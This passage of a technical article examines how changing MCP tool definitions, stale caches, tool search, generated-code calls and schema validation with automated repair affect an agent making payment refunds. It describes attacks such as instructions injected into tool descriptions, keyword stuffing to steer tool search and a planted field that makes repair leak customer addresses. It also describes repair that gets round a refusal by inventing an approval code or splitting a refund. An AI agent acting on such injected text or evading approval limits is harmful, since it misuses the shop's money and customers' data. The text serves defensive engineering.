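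A client may also fetch the list early if a call returns an unexpected error, such as one about invalid parameters. This helps with change B but not with change C.

### What an hour's lifetime can cost

Suppose the client fetches the list at 12:00 with a `ttlMs` of 3,600,000 (one hour), and the payment company changes the tool's definition at 12:05. Without a notification, the client can keep using the stale definition for 55 minutes. An agent that makes 20 refunds an hour would make about 18 calls in that time.

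After change B, the server rejects the first of those calls. If the client then fetches the list, which the rules permit but don't require, the model can repeat the refund with `customer_id`, and the shop loses a few seconds. After change C, the server accepts all 18 calls. If each customer was due 50 euros, the shop pays out 90,000 euros instead of 900.

McCaffrey considers an excessively long lifetime a minimal security risk, because clients can ignore the hint or fetch the list again if they suspect a change. Her argument works for change B but is weaker for change C, because a client that follows the hint has no reason to suspect anything until someone notices the missing money.

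Stored copies can also make the stale period longer than the stated lifetime. Many companies connect their agents to outside tools through a gateway, a shared server that forwards requests. If the payment company sets the list's `cacheScope` field to `public`, the gateway may store one copy and give it to everyone. The client counts the lifetime from when it receives the list, and MCP's two caching fields don't include the copy's age. Suppose the gateway passes on its 12:00 copy at 12:59 with the original lifetime. The client will treat the list as fresh until 13:59, 114 minutes after the change, enough time for 38 refunds. A gateway can avoid this by reducing `ttlMs` to the time remaining.

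Some gateways also keep a search index of tools, which is another copy that can go out of date. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a gateway where a scheduled job looks for recently modified servers, clears their stored definitions, fetches new ones and updates the index. The job finds these servers through the company's own register, so it may miss a change by the payment company if nobody updates the register.

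### The gap between checking and using a definition

A tool's definition can change after the client fetches it for the model to read and before the server carries out the call. In computer security, this can create a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, where something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on the result. If a support worker goes to lunch before confirming a refund, that gap may last an hour, even though the model and the network took only seconds.

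A notification doesn't close this gap unless the client also rechecks calls that are already waiting. Kim and Kang tested this with a made-up tool, which GPT-5.6 Sol called through Codex. The model left out an optional recipient because the definition it had read gave a safe default. While the call waited for permission, Kim and Kang changed the default and the server sent a notification. Codex kept the call as the model had written it, and all 12 calls held this way had the new, unauthorised effect. The test shows that the failure can happen in a real product, but with one artificial tool it can't show how often.

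The definition can also be newer than the code that carries out the call. Operators often update their instances one at a time, so old and new versions run side by side for a while. Kim and Kang ran two old and two new copies of GitHub's MCP server behind software that distributed requests at random. Whenever the model had read the new definition and an old copy handled its call, the resulting request was for a public repository instead of the intended private one. Sending all of a client's requests to the same version prevented the mismatch. The July revision removes MCP's need for such fixed routing, so operators who drop it could see more mismatches during updates.

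*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies a similar gap between an agent's separate calls. An agent might check that an order is unpaid, then cancel it after the customer has paid. The paper tests three measures: rewriting prompts to discourage risky sequences, monitoring the agent's calls, and fusing pairs of tools into single tools that check and act in one operation. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, the three measures together reduced the rate of such flaws only from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks. Fusing may also be a good solution for changing tools, since a server could check the definition's version and make the refund in one operation.

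### Shorter lifetimes

The protocol lets the payment company choose a shorter lifetime, and the shop's client can use an even shorter one. If changes come at random times, each one falls on average halfway through a lifetime. With a lifetime of T hours, an agent that makes r calls an hour will therefore make about rT/2 stale calls for each unannounced change. At 20 refunds an hour, a one-hour lifetime leads to about 10 stale calls per change, and a five-minute lifetime to fewer than one. The five-minute lifetime requires at most 12 list requests an hour.

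An experiment on stale data supports basing the lifetime of stored information on how often it changes. In *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026), an agent answered 180 questions from stored copies of a simulated company's records. The system refreshed some kinds of record daily and others every 7 or 30 days. Outdated records caused 7, 4 and 4 wrong answers when the store was 1, 14 and 28 days old. With refreshing turned off, the 28-day figure rose from 4 to 45. The risk depended on how long the system kept each kind of record relative to how often that record changed, and the age of the store itself made little difference. The study used one model and no tool definitions, but the same reasoning favours short lifetimes for stored definitions of tools that operators edit often.

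An operator can also shorten the lifetime before a planned change, as website administrators often do before moving a site to a new address. If the payment company shortens the lifetime from an hour to a minute at 11:00, every one-hour copy will have expired by 12:00. If the definition then changes at 12:05, a client that follows the lifetimes will fetch the new one for any request after 12:06. A call that was already waiting for confirmation can still be based on the old definition.

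For change B, the company could also accept both `user_id` and `customer_id` until old copies have expired. This can't work for change C, because an `amount` of 5000 could be a correct refund in either unit, and the server can't tell which definition the model read.

### Fetching the definition again before risky calls

A client can also fetch the definition again just before high-stakes calls. The protocol permits this because `tools/list` is an ordinary request and the lifetime is only a hint. The client should fetch it after the support worker has confirmed the refund, because the definition could change while the client waits for confirmation. If the definition matches the one the model read, the client sends the call. Otherwise, it has the model write a new call from the new definition.

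This check catches changes B and C in nearly all cases, and at 20 refunds an hour the extra requests are negligible. A change can still happen between the two requests. During a staggered update, the list may also come from an updated instance while the refund goes to an old one. The check does not help with change F.

### Sending the expected version with the call

A more complete solution is for the client to send the server the version of the definition it used, so that the server can reject the call if that version is out of date. Web servers have long supported something similar with the `If-Match` header, which lets a program save an edit only if the document is still the version that the program read.

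MCP has no such check for tools, because a `tools/call` request contains the tool's name and arguments but no version of its definition. Kim and Kang built one as a research extension. Their gateway sends each definition with a signed credential that identifies the definition and the server code behind it. The client stores the credential, hides it from the model and sends it back with the call. The gateway rejects any call whose credential doesn't match.

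An exact match also blocks calls that would have done no harm. In one comparison, six calls to create a private repository were waiting when the server moved to a different release. Three of them would still have created private repositories, but the other three would have created public ones. Requiring the original version blocked all six calls, while accepting the different release for every call let three public repositories be created. The researchers' full system analysed the server's source code to predict what each call would do, then completed the three safe calls and blocked the rest.

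That analysis requires the source code and a reviewed description of how each tool works, which a shop won't usually have for a payment company's server. For refunds, an exact match would probably be enough, since a needless rejection only means another attempt.

The payment company could get much of this protection without changing MCP by adding a required `definition_version` field to the tool's input schema. The field's `enum` would allow a single value, which the company would change whenever it changed the definition. A call based on an old definition would then contain an old value, and the server would have to reject it, because servers must validate their inputs. During a staggered update, an old instance would also reject calls based on the new definition. The field would protect the shop only if the company remembered to change the value each time, and introducing it would itself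 be a breaking change. The shop can't add the field itself, so if the company doesn't offer one, the shop's best option is to fetch the definition again before each refund.

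## Calling tools the agent has only just found

Dynamic invocation means building a call at run time from a definition the agent has only just read, often for a tool it has never used before. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a subscription and nobody at the shop has set up a tool for that. The agent could search the payment company's catalogue, find `cancel_subscription`, read its definition and call it. Late binding concerns when the client fixes the definition, and it works equally well for familiar tools. An agent that uses `create_refund` every day already knows which tool it wants, even if the client fetches the definition just before the call. Dynamic invocation can also happen without late binding, as when the agent searches a catalogue that a developer stored months ago and finds an old definition of a tool that is new to the model.

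Programmers have had a form of dynamic invocation since the 1990s. CORBA, a standard from 1991, lets programs in different languages and on different machines call one another. A programmer usually has the other program's interface when compiling the client. With CORBA's Dynamic Invocation Interface, a client compiled without that interface can still name an operation, assemble its arguments and send the request. This suits programs that must handle many interfaces, such as service browsers and monitoring tools. Those programs can rely on a person to know what the arguments mean, but an agent has to work that out itself.

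Agents now call tools they have only just found mainly because tool catalogues have grown. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that the definitions of 58 tools from five common servers take up about 55,000 tokens (the words or parts of words that models read), and mentions a case where definitions took up 134,000.

### Tool search

In tool search, the model queries an index of tools, and only the matching definitions enter its context. Suppose the payment company offers 200 tools. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a refund would go like this:

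1. The shop's software sends all 200 definitions along with the support worker's message, and marks most of them `defer_loading`. The model's context starts with only the search tool and the unmarked tools.
2. The model searches for "refund". The search covers the names and descriptions of tools and of their fields.
3. The search returns the names of matching tools, by default no more than five.
4. Anthropic's system replaces each name with the full definition from the shop's list.
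5. The model reads the definition of `create_refund` and writes the call as usual.

The shop sends the whole tool list with every later request, and the system uses that list to fill in the definitions of tools the model found earlier. If the client has fetched the new definition after change B, the model sees `customer_id` without searching again. If a tool found earlier is missing from the list, the request should fail with an error.

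OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a similar hosted search and another that the developer's own application runs. In the second case, the application returns full tool definitions, which stay in the conversation, and the model can call those tools in later turns without searching again. The model may therefore still be using a definition hours after it was loaded. The application can remove the definition, but the model provider then has to reprocess the rest of the conversation.

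A stale search index also has different effects in the two systems. Anthropic's built-in search uses the definitions in the request, so its results are never older than the client's list. If developers supply their own search, it returns only names, and the definitions still come from the request. A stale index could miss a new tool or match an existing one on outdated keywords, but the model would still read the client's latest definition. When an application runs the search for an OpenAI model, it returns the definition itself. If that definition comes from a stale index, the model will still read `user_id` after change B.

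The search results also depend on text that the tools' authors write. Anthropic advises developers to put common keywords in descriptions so that searches find their tools, and a hostile author can do the same. After change D, a search for ways to compensate a customer might return `issue_credit` but not `create_refund`, and the model can't choose a tool it hasn't been shown.

Tool search gives some protection against change E, because an instruction in an unrelated tool's description usually stays out of the context. The protection is weaker when a developer defers OpenAI functions individually, because the model sees every function's name and description from the start and the search adds only the input schema.

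The model still names `create_refund` and fills in its fields, so a schema check can go where it would for any other call. Anthropic's strict mode, which makes calls fit the schema, also works with deferred tools. However, according to Anthropic's *Tool reference*, strict mode does not cover tools loaded as an `mcp_toolset`, the company's built-in way of connecting to MCP servers, so the server's own validation matters more for those tools.

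An agent may also start searching for tools without anyone at the shop deciding that it should. In its automatic setting, Anthropic's software kit for agents turns on tool search when the deferrable tool definitions reach 10% of the model's context window. The payment company could push the shop's agent over that threshold by lengthening its tool descriptions.

### Generic dispatchers

A generic dispatcher is a single tool that takes the name and arguments of another tool and passes them on. The payment company could offer one with this input schema:

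```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "tool_name": { "type": "string" },
    "arguments": { "type": "object" }
  },
  "required": ["tool_name", "arguments"]
}
```

To make a refund, the model first calls a companion search tool, which returns the definition of `create_refund` as ordinary text. The model then calls the dispatcher with these inputs:

```json
{
  "tool_name": "create_refund",
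  "arguments": { "user_id": "u_1042", "amount": 5000 }
}
```

The dispatcher looks up `create_refund` and passes on the two fields. Its own schema accepts any text as a name and any object as arguments, so it would accept `user_id` after change B and even an `amount` of "fifty". A useful check has to compare the inner arguments with the current schema of `create_refund`. The dispatcher and the payment company's server behind it can both do this. The shop's client can do it only if it also obtains the inner definitions.

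A dispatcher can reach new tools even through a client that ignores change notifications, because the dispatcher's own definition stays the same. But for the same reason, a client that compares tool definitions will find no difference after any of changes A to E, so they will all look like behaviour changes to the client. Permission to use the dispatcher also covers every tool behind it, unless the permission is tied to the target tool.

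Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, combines this idea with generated code. Carey's *Code Mode* describes an MCP server whose two tools, `search` and `execute`, cover more than 2,500 operations. Each tool takes a single input, a string named `code`. The model writes one short program to search the formal description of Cloudflare's service and another to carry out the task. Carey notes that when Cloudflare adds products, the same two tools can find and call them without new tool definitions. Because the definitions stay the same, a user's client would get no sign that the agent can now do more.

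Even a faulty program passes the schema of `execute`, because the schema only requires a string. Cloudflare's *Build a Code Mode MCP server* explains how developers can offer the same two tools for their own services. The program calls a general request function with a method, a path and a body, and developers should enforce permissions and approvals inside that function before it changes anything. A schema check belongs there too, because the function receives the actual field names and values that the program has computed.

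### Calls from generated code

Generated code can also call each tool as a function of its own, with inputs taken from the tool's schema. Suppose the shop sold 20 damaged lamps and owes each customer 50 euros. The model could write this Python program:

```python
for customer in customers:
    await create_refund({"user_id": customer, "amount": 5000})
print("Refunded", len(customers), "customers")
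```

With the method in Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the refunds would go as follows:

1. The shop marks `create_refund` as callable from code and sends its definition.
2. The model writes the program, and Anthropic runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment.
3. When the program reaches `create_refund`, it pauses, and the shop's software receives an ordinary call with a name and arguments.
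4. The shop's software makes the refund and returns the result to the program, which continues with the next customer.
5. At the end, the model sees only what the program printed.

The client can check each call against the schema at step 3. After change B, this would stop the first refund before any money moved. Developers have more reason to add this check when the calls come from code, because Anthropic doesn't support strict mode for those calls. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* also tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call.

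If the agent's definition is stale after change C, the program above would pay out 100,000 euros instead of 1,000, because it ignores the result of each refund. If the model instead called the tool directly, one refund at a time, it would see the first result, perhaps "Refunded 5000 euros", and might stop. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for actions that change something or need approval, and a refund does both.

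Waiting for a person's approval can also lead an agent to repeat a call. Anthropic's sandbox waits about four minutes for a result, then gives the program a timeout error, and Claude typically tries the call again. If a support worker took five minutes to confirm a refund, the shop could pay it twice unless its software recognised the repeat.

The tool can also change while the program is paused. Anthropic says the definitions sent with a result apply for the rest of the turn, and tells developers to send the same ones as before. Sending newer definitions doesn't rewrite the program already running, which will keep using `user_id`.

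Cloudflare's simpler way of wrapping an existing MCP server in code has no lasting approval step for each call the code makes. *How Code Mode works* describes a fuller Cloudflare system that intercepts and records every call and can pause the program until a user approves. After approval, the system reruns the code from the start, using the recorded results of calls that already finished. It ends the run if the code now produces a different call, but this check would miss the payment company's switch from cents to euros if the code still produced the same refund call.

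Saved code goes out of date like any other program. Cloudflare lets developers save a program as a snippet, which the model can find and run in later tasks. Each snippet includes a list of the services it needs, and running it returns an error if one of them is unavailable. This check misses changes B and C because the payment service is still available after them. The snippet will send the outdated `user_id` and fail, or send 5000 and overpay. A shop could avoid this by storing the tool definition with the code and refusing to run the snippet if the current definition differs.

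### What the developers report

Companies that offer these methods measured the figures below.

| Method | Measurement | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool search | Anthropic: tokens in context before any work, with more than 50 tools | about 77,000 | about 8,700 |
| Tool search | Anthropic: accuracy of Claude Opus 4 with large tool libraries | 49% | 74% |
| Tool search | Anthropic: accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 with large tool libraries | 79.5% | 88.1% |
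| `search` and `execute` | Cloudflare: tokens for the definitions covering its whole service | 1.17 million | about 1,000 |
| Generated code | Anthropic: average tokens on complex research tasks | 43,588 | 27,297 |
| Generated code | Anthropic: accuracy in an internal test of knowledge retrieval | 25.6% | 28.5% |

Opus 4.5 gained much less accuracy from tool search than the older Opus 4 did, so newer models may gain even less. But Anthropic still warns in its documentation that Claude chooses tools less accurately when it has more than 30 to 50 of them.

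Cloudflare compares its server with one that offers every operation as a separate tool. Nobody would use such a server, because by Carey's account its definitions would overflow the context window of the most advanced models. A version with minimal schemas would take about 244,000 tokens, according to the project's own description, reproduced in Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server*. Even against that version the saving is over 99%, although the 1,000 tokens cover only the two tool definitions, and the results of each search use more.

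Calling tools through generated code doesn't always save money. On a project-management test with 75 tools, Anthropic found that it cut billed input tokens by about 38% without affecting accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, scores stayed the same but costs rose by about 8%, because each turn needed only one or two calls. Neither test measured how well each method works when a tool changes.

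### Tools that web pages register

An agent working in a web browser may find new tools when it opens a page. WebMCP is a proposed browser interface that lets pages offer tools to agents. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, compares such a page to an MCP server that runs in the browser. The draft is not a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. Google's Chrome team released an early preview of WebMCP on 10 February 2026, according to notes from a W3C Community Group.

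Suppose the payment company adds a refund tool to the web page where shops manage their payments. When a support worker opens the page, its script calls `registerTool` with a name, a description, an input schema and the function that makes the refund. An agent in the browser can then read the definition and call the function. The browser or the agent can check the call against the schema, and the function can check it again. Both checks rely on the page, because it supplies the schema and the function.

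A page's script can register different tools on the next visit, and on a first visit the agent has no earlier definition to compare. Pages can also define tools through ordinary web forms, so a designer who renames a form field may change a tool without thinking about agents. The WebMCP interface is also changing. According to specification.website's *WebMCP*, pages now register tools through `document.modelContext`, while earlier drafts used `navigator.modelContext`, so a robust script checks for both.

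Search Engine Journal quotes Chrome's warning that prompt injection can come from a site's tool definitions or, on an honest site, from a user's comment that a tool returns. Chrome for Developers (2026) asks sites to put an `untrustedContentHint` on tools that return other people's text and a `readOnlyHint` on tools that change nothing. These hints can help an agent treat a suspicious product review with care, but, like MCP's annotations, they are only as reliable as the site that writes them. Chrome also limits a tool's description to 500 characters, but a harmful instruction can still fit within that limit.

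### Is reading the latest definition enough?

Ordinary programs break when a tool changes because programmers wrote them for the old interface. With dynamic invocation, an agent looks up its tools as it works, so it can read the latest definition and call the tool accordingly. This works well for change B, since the model reads `customer_id` and uses it. As a general solution, dynamic invocation assumes that the definition is current and accurate, that the model follows it, and that the definition's author is trustworthy.

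A search can return an old definition. Cloudflare's sample code for a search-and-execute server downloads the service's description once and keeps it with no expiry time. If the payment company copied that code, its server could keep returning the old definition, which uses cents, after change C until someone restarted it. Clients that respond to change notifications may also deliberately delay fetching the new list. A commenter on *MCP* warns that a server that changes often could trigger too many requests, and suggests that clients fetch the list at the first notification and group any others that arrive shortly after.

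Even a current definition may be inaccurate or incomplete, and no definition would reveal change F. Anthropic points out that a schema can't express when to fill in an optional field or which conventions a service expects. In its example, a support-ticket tool's schema defines the due date as text but doesn't specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Adding sample calls to definitions raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's own tests. But samples also need updating. If the payment company changed "cents" to "euros" in its definition but left in a sample 50-euro refund with an `amount` of 5000, the definition would contradict itself.

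Models make mistakes even when they have current tool definitions. Most agents in MCPEvol-Bench did worse after the tools changed, although they had the latest definitions. An agent that searches for its tools can also fail to find the right one.

Trust is the hardest of these assumptions to defend, because reading the latest definition exposes the agent to change E. The client can compare a familiar tool's definition with an approved version, but a newly found tool has no approved version. OpenAI treats adding tools that were absent from the original request as an advanced technique, and tells developers to validate the schemas and expose only trusted definitions. Schema validation won't detect a hostile sentence in a tool's description, since a description can contain any text.

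A shop can reduce this risk by limiting searches to servers it has chosen and having a person approve each new tool before the model reads its full definition. The agent also has little reason to search for a tool it uses every day. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most frequently used tools loaded from the start, which for a support worker's agent would include `create_refund`.

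## Checking a call against the current schema, and repairing it

A model can write a call that doesn't fit the definition of `create_refund` even when it has the latest version, and a stale definition makes this more likely. In schema validation, a program called a validator checks whether the JSON of a call or result has the form its schema requires, and returns either a pass or a list of errors. The validator doesn't use a model, so it is fast and gives the same answer every time.

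After change B, a validator with the new schema would find two errors in last week's call:

```
customer_id: required field is missing
user_id: field is not allowed
```

The second error appears only because the schema sets `additionalProperties` to `false`. If the company had left that keyword out and later renamed an optional field, such as `note`, calls with the old name would still pass validation, and the server might ignore the text in that field.

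After change C, the same call passes because the validator doesn't check the description. It also passes after changes A, D, E and F, so a validator alone catches only one of the six changes, B.

### Where to run the check

The client, a gateway or the server can validate a call. The client can stop a faulty call before it leaves the shop, and it has the support worker's message. But if its copy of the schema is out of date after change B, it lets the old call through and may block a corrected one that uses `customer_id`. After a validation error from the server, the client should therefore fetch the tool list again before the model tries to fix the call.

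A single rule at a gateway can cover all of a company's agents. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, points out that a gateway can check the arguments together with the caller's identity, so a shop could stop trainees from refunding more than 100 euros. Under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), web requests carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the body. According to MCP, servers reject a request whose header and body don't match. To check the arguments, the gateway still has to read the body and keep its own copy of the schema up to date.

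The server has the schema that matches its code, and the specification requires it to validate every input. It can also check whether customer `u_1042` exists and how much that customer paid. But the shop can't confirm that the payment company's server does any of this, which is a good reason to validate on both sides.

### What a fuller schema can express

Until July 2026, MCP's formal definition of an input schema provided only for `type`, `properties` and `required` at the top level. McBride and Hungerford (2026), in *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12*, proposed allowing the whole 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, and the July revision adopted the change. A schema can now require a call to match exactly one of several patterns (`oneOf`), define a piece once and reuse it (`$defs` and `$ref`), or make one field depend on another (`if` and `then`).

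Suppose the payment company wants an approval number for refunds above 1,000 euros. It could add an optional `approval_id` field and this rule:

```json
"if": {
  "required": ["amount"],
  "properties": { "amount": { "exclusiveMinimum": 100000 } }
},
"then": { "required": ["approval_id"] }
```

Previously the company would have put this rule in the description, where only the model would read it, or in the server's code, where the model wouldn't see it.

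The rule could catch some mistakes after change C. If the company switched to euros and lowered the threshold to 1000, last week's `amount` of 5000 would exceed it, and the validator would reject the call for lacking an approval number. But a refund of 8 euros, written as 800, would still pass and pay out 800 euros. If the company forgot to change the threshold, refunds of up to 100,000 euros would need no approval.

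Richer schemas can also cause problems. McBride and Hungerford warn that older clients may reject schemas with the new keywords or fail to validate them. They also cite a bug in FastMCP, a popular kit for building servers, in which schemas that used `$ref` without declaring an object type broke every tool on the server. A developer's edit to one tool could therefore have stopped refunds too.

A `$ref` can also point to a web address. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids clients and servers from fetching such addresses automatically, because a hostile definition could make them request pages inside a company's private network. The ban also helps guard against unnoticed changes to a tool. If part of a schema were fetched from an outside address, the address's owner could alter that part without changing the definition's own text, and a comparison of definitions would miss it.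 The specification also recommends limiting a schema's depth and validation time, since a maliciously complicated schema could tie up the validator.

### Checking the result

An output schema lets a client validate a tool's results. The payment company could replace its plain-text result with a whole-number field called `refunded_cents` and a `status` field whose `enum` allows only `refunded` and `pending`. The server must then return results that fit the schema, and the client should check that they do.

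Suppose change C also renamed the result field to `refunded_euros`. A client with the stale definition would find that the first result didn't match it and could stop after one overpayment instead of 18. An `enum` also leaves no room for injected instructions, unlike free text. However, the Model Context Protocol recommends that servers also send the same data as ordinary text for older clients. If a client validates the structured copy but shows the model the text copy, the model receives text that hasn't been checked.

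### Constraining the model as it writes

Constrained generation applies the schema while the model writes the call. At each step, software rules out every next token that would break the schema, which can prevent malformed calls. But it uses whichever schema the client supplied, so with a stale definition after change B, it would force the model to write `user_id`. Caldeira also notes that these systems enforce only the parts of JSON Schema they support, so a conditional rule like the one on approvals may still need a validator.

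A required field can make constrained generation risky. If the model doesn't have the customer's number, the schema still requires some text in `user_id`, so the model may invent a number that a validator would accept.

### Letting the model correct its call

When a validator rejects a call, the client can show the errors to the model and ask for a new call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports this by reporting invalid inputs as tool execution errors. Its *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* explains that clients tend to handle protocol errors themselves, without showing the model what was wrong with its call.

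Caldeira built a demonstration with a made-up bank tool, `transfer_funds`, which requires an approval code for transfers above 10,000 dollars. One version stated the rule only in its description, and the other also put it in the schema. The agent called each version to transfer 12,500 dollars but left out the code. The description-only version returned "transfer rejected", which could also have meant that the account was empty, and the agent gave up. The version with the rule in its schema returned an error saying that `compliance_approval_code` was missing. The agent copied the code from the user's message, and the transfer went through on the second attempt.

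This was one scripted example, and Caldeira left the code out of the first call because a capable model would often have included it. The example shows how a precise error makes a correction possible, but not how often such corrections succeed.

### SchemaShield-Lite

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* tests a repair method called SchemaShield-Lite, which requires no retraining of the model:

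1. The model reads the request and the changed tool definitions, and writes a call.
2. A validator checks the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. If the call passes, no repair takes place.
3. If the call names no tool, the model sees the request and the visible tools again and writes a call that names one.
4. If a call to a visible tool is still invalid, the model receives the conversation, a short summary of the tool, the faulty call and the errors. It gets one attempt to write a replacement. Where the model provider allows it, the software forces the replacement to use the same tool.

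After change B, step 4 would give the model the two errors about `customer_id` and `user_id`, and it would probably just rename the field.

The researchers tested the method mainly on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They took 300 conversations from DICE-BENCH, where several people mention the details a call needs, and 200 single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). They added outdated examples or marketing language to tool descriptions, renamed or reordered fields, and added look-alike tools. On the changed tools, repair raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-300 and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL-200.

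Any second attempt might have helped, so they also compared the method with simpler retries. These scores come from separate runs and differ slightly from the main ones:

| What happened after the first call | DICE-300 | BFCL-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| The model answered the same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| The model learned that the call was invalid and saw the tools' names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
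| SchemaShield-Lite | 81.3% | 79.5% |

Repeating the prompt gained at most two points, so the improvement must come from the extra information and the focus on one tool. Step 3 also matters because without it, the software had no tool to check the call against, and accuracy after repair was 78.0% on DICE-300 and 72.5% on BFCL-200.

On DICE-300, the model got 22 calls wrong after the tools changed that it had got right before, and the method recovered 19 of them. On BFCL-200, it recovered 33 of 45 such calls. Other gains were unrelated to the changes. Of the 29 extra correct answers on DICE-300, 10 were to questions the model had also failed with the original tools.

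The researchers saw no case in which repair broke a correct call, but this was largely to be expected, because a correct call normally passes the validator and never reaches the repair step. Repair also can't help with a wrong call that passes. On changed tools, 22 of 85 wrong calls on DICE-300 and 11 of 84 on BFCL-200 passed the validator. Real tools would probably produce more of these, since the study never changed what a tool does.

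The extra work is considerable. The software attempted a repair on 16% of the DICE-300 calls and 32% of the BFCL-200 calls. Overall, it used 33% more tokens on DICE-300 and 47% more on BFCL-200. In a timed rerun on BFCL-200, each repair took 13 seconds on average, or about 3.5 seconds per request averaged over all requests. A support worker could tolerate waiting 13 seconds for an occasional refund, but an agent making hundreds of calls might not finish in time.

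Preventing mistakes may be nearly as effective as repairing them. In a separate comparison on BFCL-200, the researchers put a short, uniform summary of each tool in the first prompt and made no repairs. Accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 82.0% for repair without the summaries, even though the software identified the correct tool for the repair step.

### Results on other models

The gains vary greatly between models. On BFCL-200, the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 63.5% to 84.5%. Llama-4-Scout improved only from 63.5% to 66.5%, and the method recovered just 1 of the 11 calls that the changes had broken. That model often failed to name a tool, even when asked again, so the software couldn't repair 43 of its calls.

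The tool changes did little harm to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which fell from 86.5% to 84.0% and rose to 86.0% with repair, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, so with a current one, renamed fields may rarely cause malformed calls as long as the definitions are up to date. Repair would then be most useful when a definition is stale.

### Which changes did the damage

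The researchers also made each kind of change separately on DICE-300. Adding a look-alike tool lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, changing descriptions lowered it by 1.3, and changing fields lowered it by 0.7. All three together lowered it by 5.0. The effect of changing fields is too small to distinguish from chance, because 0.7 points is only two more wrong answers in 300 conversations, and the model's accuracy on the unchanged tools varied by one point between these runs.

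In MCPEvol-Bench, by contrast, rewording a description did almost as much harm as adding a tool. The tasks partly explain the difference. Each DICE-300 conversation started with a single available tool and needed one call, so a new description could hardly lead the model to the wrong tool. MCPEvol-Bench tasks offered many tools and took several calls, so a misleading phrase had many more chances to cause an error.

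The edits also differed in that the DICE-300 descriptions kept the tool's purpose the same, while some of those in MCPEvol-Bench listed new abilities. For a shop, a typo correction is therefore probably harmless, but a description that lists a new ability is worth testing.

SchemaShield-Lite would probably have recovered little of the loss in MCPEvol-Bench, where malformed calls didn't increase significantly.

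### Valid calls can still be useless

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) show the same limit in a small experiment. They gave an agent software faults to diagnose with tools that search logs, read files and run tests. They presented each tool's rules as prose, as a JSON Schema, or as a JSON Schema with detailed error messages. All three versions contained the same information.

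The agent made an average of 5.39 invalid calls per run with prose and 3.72 with either schema version. But valid calls that did nothing for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03, so the total number of bad calls, including those that failed while running, barely fell, from 6.86 to 6.75. The agent solved no task in any version.

The detailed error messages made no difference in this experiment, although error reports seemed to help in SchemaShield-Lite. The most likely reason is the model, which had only half a billion parameters and was too weak for the eight tasks. The result therefore doesn't show whether schemas help a capable agent finish its work.

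### Changing only the faulty part

SchemaShield-Lite has the model write the whole call again, so a repair to one field could alter another. The model might correct `user_id` and, in the same attempt, change the amount. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractRL*, instead have the model write a patch, a short list of edits to particular fields. For change B, one edit would be enough:

```json
[{ "op": "move", "from": "/user_id", "path": "/customer_id" }]
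```

The software discards any patch that touches a protected field, refers to a field that doesn't exist, or contains too many edits. It applies the others and validates the resulting call. The model gets at most two attempts and can abstain. A call reaches the tool only if it passes validation, and the software records each patch.

Hu and colleagues trained small models for this, first on examples of correct patches and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The score was

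`R = S − aC − br − cU − dT`

where `S` is 1 if the repaired call does what the user intended and 0 otherwise. The other terms are penalties for edits to unrelated fields (`C`), extra attempts (`r`), prohibited actions (`U`) and tokens written (`T`), with weights `a` to `d`. The second stage of training raised the success rate from 91.9% to 93.8%.

In another test, four methods received the same faulty calls and the same error reports:

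| Method | Calls with the intended result | Tokens written | Unrelated edits per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractRL | 93.6% | 34 | 0.017 |
| Patches learned from examples only | 90.8% | 45 | 0.049 |
| Rewriting the whole call | 91.5% | 137 | 0.188 |
| Rewriting it with constrained generation | 88.8% | 146 | 0.174 |

The success rates are close, but rewriting the whole call changed unrelated fields about 11 times as often as ContractRL did. For a refund, that matters more than the saved tokens. A separate comparison also shows how poorly validity predicts success. Constrained generation produced the most valid calls, 99.0% against ContractRL's 97.7%, but only 86.6% had the intended result, against 93.1%. (The methods saw somewhat different error reports in that comparison.)

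ContractRL did less well on harder faults. It succeeded on 95.0% of calls with one faulty field, 79.4% of those with several faults or an ambiguous error report, and 74.5% of those where the error report pointed to the wrong field. The researchers created the faults by damaging correct calls, so these results don't show how well the method works on a real company's updates.

### When a repair does harm

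A rejected call is sometimes the only sign that something is wrong, and automatic repair can remove that sign. The SchemaShield-Lite paper acknowledges that its method could hide an attack that adds a malicious tool. If the model names no tool, step 3 has it choose from all visible tools, including any just added. Even a legitimate new tool, such as `issue_credit` in change D, could receive a call meant for `create_refund`.

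Repair can also bypass a refusal. Suppose the support worker asks for a refund of 1,200 euros, and the server rejects the request because it has no approval number. An agent that treats this as a fault to fix might invent a number or make two refunds of 600 euros. Caldeira insists that the agent may copy an approval code from an authorised source but never make one up. SchemaShield-Lite, by contrast, prompts the model to infer all required fields from the conversation. That is reasonable for a benchmark in which the conversation always contains the answer, but dangerous when the missing field is an approval code.

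The same instruction could leak data. If an intruder on the payment company's server added a required `customer_address` field, the validator would report it as missing, and the repair step would have the model find the address and send it.

These dangers are a reason to limit repair rather than abandon it. A repair should correct the form of a call and leave its target and permissions alone. The shop's client could enforce this with a few rules:

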